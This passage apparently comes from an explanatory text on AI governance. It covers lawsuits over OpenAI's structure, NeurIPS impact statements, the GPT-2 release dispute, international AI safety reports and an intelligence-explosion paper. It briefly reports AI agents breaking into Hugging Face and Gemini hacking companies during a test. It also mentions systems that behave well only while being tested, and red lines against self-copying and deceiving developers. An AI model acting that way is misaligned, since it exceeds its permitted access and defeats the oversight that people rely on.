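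On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

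Two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The court did not have to decide whether they were right. Musk said he would appeal but had not filed a notice of appeal by August. The rest of the case, mainly about competition law, was continuing alongside mediation.

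A donor who watches a charity change gradually faces a version of Collingridge's dilemma. If he sues early, he may have little evidence of a breach, but if he waits until the change is obvious, he may miss the deadline to sue. Attorneys general are in a better position because they can set conditions before a change happens, as Jennings and Bonta did.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has no nonprofit parent. Instead, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of the directors and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic and some of its long-standing shareholders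 can enforce the trust, but the public cannot. The trust and the corporate form help protect the company's purpose, but neither obliges it to give away any of its profits.

### Sharing the gains within and between countries

By 2026 OpenAI was also proposing to share ownership with the American government. Not For Private Gain describes its proposal that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake. At OpenAI's late-2026 valuation, its stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Unlike a pledge based on profits, shares have value while a company is still losing money, and a government that owned them could enforce its rights like any other shareholder. The benefit to citizens would depend on how the government used the money.

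OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or hand over existing ones, possibly including the foundation's. If the shares came from the foundation, OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing. A charity for all humanity would also be giving its shares to one country's treasury, which is hard to reconcile with the Asilomar participants' wish to share prosperity "to benefit all of humanity".

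AI companies are also making voluntary contributions. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with money from their businesses. Not For Private Gain objected that the foundation's money is supposed to serve a separate charitable purpose, so OpenAI's business should have paid for anything it would have funded anyway. Workers have no right to these donations and cannot demand more if the money runs out.

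People in other countries have an even weaker claim. *Democratising AI* says one aim of profit-sharing is to keep the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag from widening, and O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause partly to allow money to go to other countries. The OpenAI Foundation could also spend money abroad, since its mission covers everyone. But its directors decide where the money goes, and the officials who can hold them to their duty to "all of humanity" answer to voters in California and Delaware.

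## Rules for researchers on social impact and publication

Most AI researchers produce papers, and in computer science much of the best work appears at conferences, whose organisers accept or reject each paper after other researchers have reviewed it. The organisers of a big conference can therefore set conditions for thousands of authors at once. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, began to require authors to write about their work's effects on society.

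### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include an impact statement on the possible effects of their research on society, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement didn't count towards the eight-page limit, so they could write as much as they liked. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes official guidance under which researchers whose work was very theoretical could simply declare that the requirement did not apply to them.

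The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science. Their examples included methods or data that reinforce unfair bias, and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Reviewers could flag ethical problems, and a team of ethics experts would then look at the paper.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who chaired the next conference, explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. Under NeurIPS's instructions (2021), authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a", point to the relevant part of the paper and can add a sentence or two of explanation. One question is whether they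 have discussed the potential negative effects of their work on society. Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection, and the chairs wanted reviewers to reward authors for being candid about harms, not punish them.

Any discussion of harms now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could use the extra page for more results instead.

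Ethics review of flagged papers continued alongside the checklist. NeurIPS (2021) also issued ethics guidelines, with questions such as whether a dataset contains information that identifies people. Ethics reviewers comment on a paper, the authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers consider both. Only the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they expected to do so only "in extreme cases".

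ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on computers and language, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. The two other leading machine-learning conferences set different rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made an impact statement compulsory in 2024, but offered authors a ready-made sentence for papers whose consequences were the usual ones for the field. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had authors acknowledge a code of ethics and left a separate ethics statement optional. By 2025 NeurIPS was rejecting papers that lacked the checklist, which by then included a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.

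### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. In 185 of the papers, or 10 per cent, the authors had effectively opted out. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was two words ("Not applicable"). Authors in theoretical fields opted out far more often than those working on applications.

| Subject area | Share opting out | Average length in words |
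|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

People who prove theorems unsurprisingly had less to write about society, but applied fields also differed. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field behind face recognition, averaged 166 words, while those in papers on language averaged 223, excluding one extremely long statement.

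Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to find out whether authors dwelt on benefits. The average statement contained 4.6 words for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". Words for "strength" were about twice as common as words for "limitation". The researchers call this a crude measure. For instance, an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit but may not use any of the listed words.

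Priyanka Nanayakkara and co-authors read a sample of 300 statements more closely, and their findings, which Ashurst and colleagues summarise, support the same conclusion. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any. Bias came up in 24 per cent of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent and privacy in 19 per cent. Only 10 per cent dealt with the environment and 6 per cent with labour. In 2023, most of the people who explained why they had signed the pause letter mentioned lost jobs. AI researchers in 2020 may have been overlooking a harm that would soon worry many people, or they may not have thought that their own paper would contribute to it.

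In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, also cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement and nearly half had spent less than one hour, though 16 per cent had asked someone for outside help. Some supporters of the rule valued the thinking more than the resulting text.

Nobody had clearly explained what the statement was for, which was part of the trouble. Researchers often see the phrase "broader impact" in funding applications, where the point is to advertise benefits. Some NeurIPS authors wrote only about benefits to society, others wrote about effects on their own technical field, and one group considered only the next six months.

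Ashurst and colleagues also suspect that researchers have reasons to stick to minor risks, or to risks that don't threaten their employers. Almost four in ten papers had at least one author from industry, and 16 per cent had one from Google's parent company, Alphabet. But authors from industry did not opt out more often than academics. The opt-out rate was 7 per cent for papers written entirely in industry, although that figure is based on only eight papers, and 11 per cent for those written entirely in universities.

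These numbers cover only accepted papers, about a fifth of the more than 9,400 submitted. They also measure the length and vocabulary of the statements much better than how much thought went into them, since a careful author may need only three sentences and a long statement can be padding. One year's statements cannot show what authors would have written after a few years of practice and better guidance.

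### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 included the longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the researchers who wrote the paper had worked mainly on these questions. OpenAI had good reason to take care because its previous language model had caused the first large public dispute over withholding an AI model.

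OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a technical paper about it, but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It had already written in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less over time for safety and security reasons. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also wanted AI researchers to start discussing when to withhold their work before they built something much more dangerous.

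Many researchers objected to OpenAI withholding GPT-2. Without the model, they could not check OpenAI's results or study how to detect the text it produced. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" did not reassure them. Others pointed out that any well-funded group could build the same model from the published paper, which would mean OpenAI was mainly keeping it from academics who could not afford to train their own.

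OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had monitored how people used the smaller versions and had given outside researchers private access to the larger ones. Some of these researchers found that readers often judged GPT-2's text credible, and others found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

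Both sides could claim this proved them right, since the model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Misuse of a text generator is also hard to spot, because a good fake looks like ordinary writing. The objection that others could rebuild the model held up better. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-size model, so withholding it had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

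Researchers were less hostile to the principle than the dispute suggested. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers between OpenAI's August and November releases. About 59 per cent supported review before publication for work that had some chance of causing harm, and only 22 per cent thought researchers must always share the trained model.

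OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers and did not release the model. A company that does this can watch for misuse and cut off a user, which it cannot do once people have their own copies. It also earns money from selling access, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety influenced the decision. Companies that publish their models still argue, as OpenAI's critics did in 2019, that independent researchers need the models.

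As of 2026, the leading companies justify releases mainly with tests. They publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for models with those capabilities. This is an improvement on 2019, when OpenAI had to guess how people might use GPT-2. But the companies largely write their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Outside bodies still rarely have power over a release. Even OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt releases, belongs to the foundation that owns part of the company.

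### Outside pressure and researchers' own motives

Before any of these rules existed, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2017) warned in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* that a rule can fail because of how researchers feel about it. He distinguished between extrinsic measures, which put pressure on researchers from outside, and intrinsic measures, which make them want to build beneficial AI. Laws, institutional policies and financial incentives are extrinsic. They generally assume that researchers would otherwise choose something else, so someone has to check compliance and punish violations.

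Baum argued that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures, although intrinsic ones matter at least as much. Researchers' attitudes can also decide whether an extrinsic measure works. Dog owners mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs because they accept the reason for these laws, even though hardly anyone enforces them. A ban on flag burning, however, might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Baum feared that AI researchers who resent a rule could likewise do more harm than if there had been no rule.

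Baum's intrinsic measures come from social psychology. People who want safer AI can build social norms that favour it, choose messengers whom researchers respect, present the message attractively and stigmatise harmful work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes further suggestions from Baum, such as telling researchers that they are good people and that concern for safety does not threaten their jobs. Another is to get them to declare publicly that they care about safe AI, and to remind them when they fall short. This relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against what they have said. If Baum is right, some of the effect of the 2015 letter on beneficial AI may have been on the people who signed it.

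The evidence for this is fairly thin. Baum found little research on how to promote beneficial AI, so he borrowed examples from other areas, such as environmental protection. The flag-burning example describes what people believe would happen, not something anyone observed. Still, his distinction is useful for judging the conference rules, because the organisers were trying to change motives through a requirement.

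NeurIPS required authors to write a social impact statement in 2020, but it couldn't make them think about the subject. It set no standard of quality and didn't reward good statements, so the rule depended on authors' goodwill. They showed more of it than one might expect, as three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they were free to write "not applicable". But two hours is not much time to consider the effects of several months' work, and some researchers complained about the rule on social media. The statements don't show whether the rule made authors more concerned about society or only more irritated. Finding out would have required a survey of the same people before and after.

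The 2021 checklist fits Baum's argument better in some ways. The chairs tested the questions with volunteers, promised to treat honest answers kindly, and put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see it early. But it is also easier to complete without thinking, since answering "yes" takes less effort than writing a paragraph. ICML's ready-made sentence probably causes very little resentment, but it requires even less thought because an author can satisfy the rule by copying it.

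Ethics review depends less on authors' attitudes because it can end in rejection. It works best where the problem is visible in the paper, such as private data the authors should not have used. Reviewers have much less evidence when the harm depends on what other people build with a general method years later, and most public warnings about AI concern this kind of harm.

OpenAI used something closer to an intrinsic measure with GPT-2. It could not make other laboratories withhold their models, so it tried to set a norm by example. Baum had stressed the choice of messenger, and many researchers suspected this messenger, OpenAI, of seeking publicity. They spent much of the dispute arguing about the company's motives.

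Baum's approach and conferences in general are also limited because norms among researchers influence the people who write papers, but in a large company someone else may decide whether to release a model. A researcher who sincerely wants AI to benefit society can try to persuade that person, refuse to help, or leave.

### A code for safety research

The rules so far deal with harm from AI research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is about how far to believe research that is meant to prevent harm. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, argues that safety researchers need stricter epistemic norms, which are a community's standards for accepting a claim as knowledge, than their colleagues do.

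Most AI researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance, but a safety researcher has to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone tries to make it do them. If the system behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests, the remaining 0.1 per cent matters most. The test results may also be unreliable, because an advanced system might behave well only while people are testing it. Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight principles.

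| Principle | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models unless there is a documented danger |
| Integrity | Report failures and null results, funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports |
| Verification | Get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety result |
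| Care of materials | Keep data and models in versions that others can find and cite |
| Organised scepticism | Publish critics' attempts to break the result alongside the paper |
| Uncertainty | Maintain a register of what remains unknown |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture clearly and appoint devil's advocates |

The requirements would be stricter for claims with greater potential consequences. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. All eight principles would apply to claims that a company or government uses to justify deploying a system.

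Navaie also sets out a procedure for withholding dangerous material. A committee with at least one independent safety reviewer would describe who might misuse the material and how, consider ways to reduce the danger, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Its members would sign a public record stating what kind of material they had withheld, and outsiders could challenge the decision before a committee with some new members. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it explained its fears and shared the model privately with researchers before releasing it to everyone. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and critics had no way to appeal it.

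In Baum's terms, most of the code is extrinsic. Navaie expects some researchers to follow it only for show, and suggests spot audits and a lottery to choose which results an independent team checks. He also wants people to earn career credit for finding flaws, which could change what researchers want to do. He thinks laboratories could adopt the first five principles immediately, but the last three would need a change of culture.

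The evidence for the code is still slight. Navaie examined ten papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine had a substantial discussion of limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and all four were papers about that kind of testing. Navaie calculates that, even allowing for the small sample, the true share of papers with an independent check is unlikely to exceed 28 per cent. This is plausible, but it relies on a reading of ten papers by one person, who also proposed the remedy.

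In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 for the scoring system. Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. People can apparently apply the scores consistently, at least on a few papers. The audit cannot show that papers with higher scores are more likely to be right, or that following the code would have prevented a mistake.

The scoring system also needs some correction. The eighth principle in the list of duties is about labelling conjecture and challenging bias, but in the scoring table it is named "decision relevance", and researchers earn full marks for explaining how decision-makers should use their results. An author could do everything the duty requires and still score badly. Navaie is extending the pilot to at least 30 papers, with a second person coding them.

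## Joint papers and international scientific reports

A minister who wants to know how dangerous AI is cannot read thousands of research papers, and the 22-word Statement on AI Risk doesn't explain how its signatories reached their view. Scientists can help by writing an assessment, which weighs the published evidence on a question and identifies what is still unknown. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has written such reports for governments since 1990. Governments commissioned the first one on advanced AI in November 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the Statement.

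### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at a summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the report because they wanted a shared account of what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they carry. Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. The UK government (2025) agreed with the other countries to provide a secretariat until the report has a permanent international home.

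The principles in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) commit the writers to summarising up-to-date research through an open process. The UK government named the IPCC as one inspiration for these principles. Bengio's team published *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) six months after the summit, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the following January. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026.

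More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. They sent early drafts to specialists in each subject. They then sent a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decided which comments to accept, and the panel could give only technical feedback. The UK government expects panel members to promote the findings in their countries.

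The writers record disagreement mainly by describing the competing views. On jobs, for example, they say some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. They also list gaps in the evidence on each subject. The UK government said the interim report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". This approach is more informative than an open letter, which includes only what all its signatories could accept. But the writers' summary doesn't give the number of economists who hold each view, so readers can't tell whether opinion is evenly split or only a few disagree.

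The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated aim is to bring together evidence for policymakers, and leaving out recommendations probably also makes it easier for governments with very different policies to nominate people to the same panel. The writers thereby avoid questions of value, but they still influence policy by choosing what to cover. In 2026 they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. They wanted to concentrate on the most uncertain questions and leave broader ones to other bodies.

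Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared for serious harm.

The dilemma is especially sharp for the pace of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible between now and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They illustrate this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios run from stagnation to faster improvement. Giving such a wide range is honest, but a government could use it to support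 almost any policy.

### How it differs from the IPCC

The IPCC and the AI report both leave policy choices to governments, but they give governments very different roles in the text.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments, which nominate authors | A chair and over 30 writers, advised by nominees of about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
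| Government approval | Delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line | None; the writers have full discretion |
| Speed | A full assessment every five to seven years or so | A full edition about once a year, with shorter updates |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and a delegation can hold out for milder wording. But a government that has approved a sentence about climate change will find it awkward to dispute that sentence later. No government has approved the AI report's findings. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but these commit their countries to very little. The edition's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

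The IPCC's reporting schedule would be too slow for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) considered even a yearly report too slow, so in October they issued a first "Key Update" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on capabilities. Bengio and colleagues issued a second in November, on safeguards.

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which they defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't seem to meet that definition, so it doesn't prove them wrong. But anyone who relied on the report that August would have missed the most important new evidence on loss of control.

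### Agreement between rivals

Some scientists wanted to go beyond describing risks and agree on limits, particularly between China and the West. Bengio, Russell and two computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A small invited group first met in Britain in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants publish a short joint statement after each meeting. In Beijing they recalled how scientists had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, so the Pugwash conferences are a clear precedent.

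The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" for AI. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its developers. In Shanghai, where Hinton took part, the group asked governments to agree on red lines that they could verify.

It is difficult to verify compliance with the red line on self-improvement, under which AI may not improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. If a researcher approves a goal on Monday and an AI system works towards it for a week, two countries could disagree about whether the researcher had approved the work. Chinese and Western scientists have agreed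 on the wording, but they have no power to bind a company or a government to one interpretation of it.

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement about which research on AI safety matters most. Singapore's government brought researchers together for it in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and published the second edition that July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the new edition. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from several governments' AI safety institutes.

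In 2025 the contributors divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. In 2026 they added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also wrote a companion report with ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. One principle is that an agent should have access only to what its task requires, and another is that people should be able to interrupt it.

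Competing companies can support such an agenda without giving up much, since better safety research helps all of them and the consensus does not oblige anyone to slow down. The 2015 letter on beneficial AI attracted a similarly broad group for much the same reason. The contributors to the consensus acknowledged the limits of research, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. They also listed defining clear, workable red lines as a research priority, two years after the Beijing meeting had proposed some.

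### The United Nations panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the broadest political backing of these bodies. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, according to Minkara, who works at the UN's information centre in Washington. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and European countries in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

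Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as Secretary-General António Guterres announced at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

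The panel covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. According to beSpacific's *UN*, the panel also warned that policymakers may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it. Two international bodies have now described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, though Bengio leads both.

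The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Guterres drew the political conclusion himself at the launch, where he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This lets the scientists keep to the evidence while a politician argues for action, but it may not convince the American government, which opposed the panel from the start.

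### Two papers that nobody commissioned

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors warned in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science*, that companies were racing to build AI systems that could act autonomously while safety research lagged behind. They asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability levels, and to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

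The third was a judgement about priorities, which a review of the evidence could not have produced, so the interim International AI Safety Report, published the same month under the same chair, could not have included it.

In September 2026 a group of 22 revisited Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose AAAI panel had been sceptical of the idea in 2009. The paper focused on software, because developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years. It cited Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose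 from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Chan and colleagues estimated how large an AI workforce could become. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, a few thousand people now do this work at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

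A large workforce alone would not cause an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find. Good had simply assumed that they would not become much harder. Chan and colleagues used a formula from economics to show what his assumption requires:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1.

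Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

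The evidence for these numbers is much weaker than the arithmetic. For two of the three areas, plausible values of r extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so progress could also fade. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more powerful hardware. The formula also doesn't account for shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all this. They add that a software-driven explosion appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and that nobody yet knows whether they do. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that the stakes are high enough to prepare for one.

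Chan and colleagues wrote that policymakers should urgently find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or direct an explosion in AI capabilities, and prepare society for its effects. They wrote that policymakers "should consider" most of the specific measures, including compulsory reporting by companies, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and emergency plans. They also warned that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

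Reporters often made the paper sound more certain than it is. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), the news site Axios stated that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, while the paper uses "could". Olson explained later in the article that the authors considered it far from certain. A Chinese financial site put the five weeks in the headline of *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文* (董) but mentioned the conditions only in the body of the article.

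In South Korea, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) said the researchers themselves believe that AI could automate most months-long research projects within two years, whereas the paper attributes a similar date to "some tentative extrapolations". The headline of *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…"지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망"* (최, 2026) linked an intelligence explosion directly to human extinction, which Chan and colleagues mention only as the most extreme of several possible outcomes. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which relays The Guardian, said the researchers regard automated research as the most likely source of an explosion. The paper makes the weaker claim that software deserves particular attention in the near term.

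GovAI, the research institute where the first author works, also made the paper's message sharper, as reporters had. Its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, recommends "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" as one way to meet an urgent priority, and it omits much of the paper's caution.

### The same authors in different roles

Six of the paper's 22 authors had formal roles in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired it, Hinton was a senior adviser, Sören Mindermann advised the chair, and three others were in the writing group. In February the report listed faster progress as one of several plausible paths and made no recommendations. In September these six joined others in urging heads of government to prepare for faster progress. The difference reflects both new evidence and the rules each group worked under. People who read only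 the official report would not learn how worried some of its contributors are.

The authors from companies add a different kind of authority. When OpenAI's chief scientist agrees that his company's work could lead to a loss of human control, the concern is harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy. But these authors also have an interest in how governments respond, and they produced some of the evidence themselves. Clark, for example, co-wrote the Anthropic report that the paper cites for the share of code written by AI.

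Readers also need to know in what capacity people are writing. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) states that the company authors signed as individuals, but the paper lists their employers without saying that they signed as individuals. The paper gives Dawn Song's affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, while 정 describes her as a vice-president at Meta.

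The choice of authors matters even more when the same few people work on several of the documents. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, helped found the Dialogues, sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee and co-wrote both papers. Mindermann, who is much less famous, was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and also co-wrote both papers. Governments that find the same warning in all these documents may think that independent groups have confirmed it, when it comes partly from the same people.

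The official reports include some sceptics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will probably change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, both had roles in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in the September paper, as HotNews.ro noted. The IPCC limits this problem by drawing on hundreds of authors and replacing many of them for each assessment. The AI bodies could do the same, or let contributors publish signed reservations, as Joliot-Curie and Muller did in the footnotes to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

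## Warnings from people inside AI companies

Scientists who write international reports depend heavily on what AI companies choose to publish. The companies' employees know much more, because they use models months before release, see internal test results, and know how many people really work on safety. In the summer of 2026, outsiders learned that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype the company had never meant to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed the hacks in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

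Employees are a better source on facts like these than on the future. An engineer may know how a model behaved last week but be no better than an outsider at predicting whether later models will escape human control. Most employees also see only one company, and often only one team.

### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, which protect trade secrets but can also cover evidence of danger. Some companies have also used non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise the company even if they reveal nothing secret. Employees also have a financial reason not to risk their jobs. They often receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. In the United States,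 a worker on an H-1B visa, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change visa or leave.

Loyalty also matters, since many safety researchers joined their company because they thought it would be more careful than its rivals. They may reasonably believe that they can do more good by arguing with managers than by quitting and being replaced by someone less worried.

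Geoffrey Hinton faced few of these pressures when he left Google in the spring of 2023, at the age of 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Hinton revealed no secrets, but people listened because he had helped invent the technology and had given up his job to criticise it. A younger colleague would have had far more to lose by doing the same.

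### The right to warn

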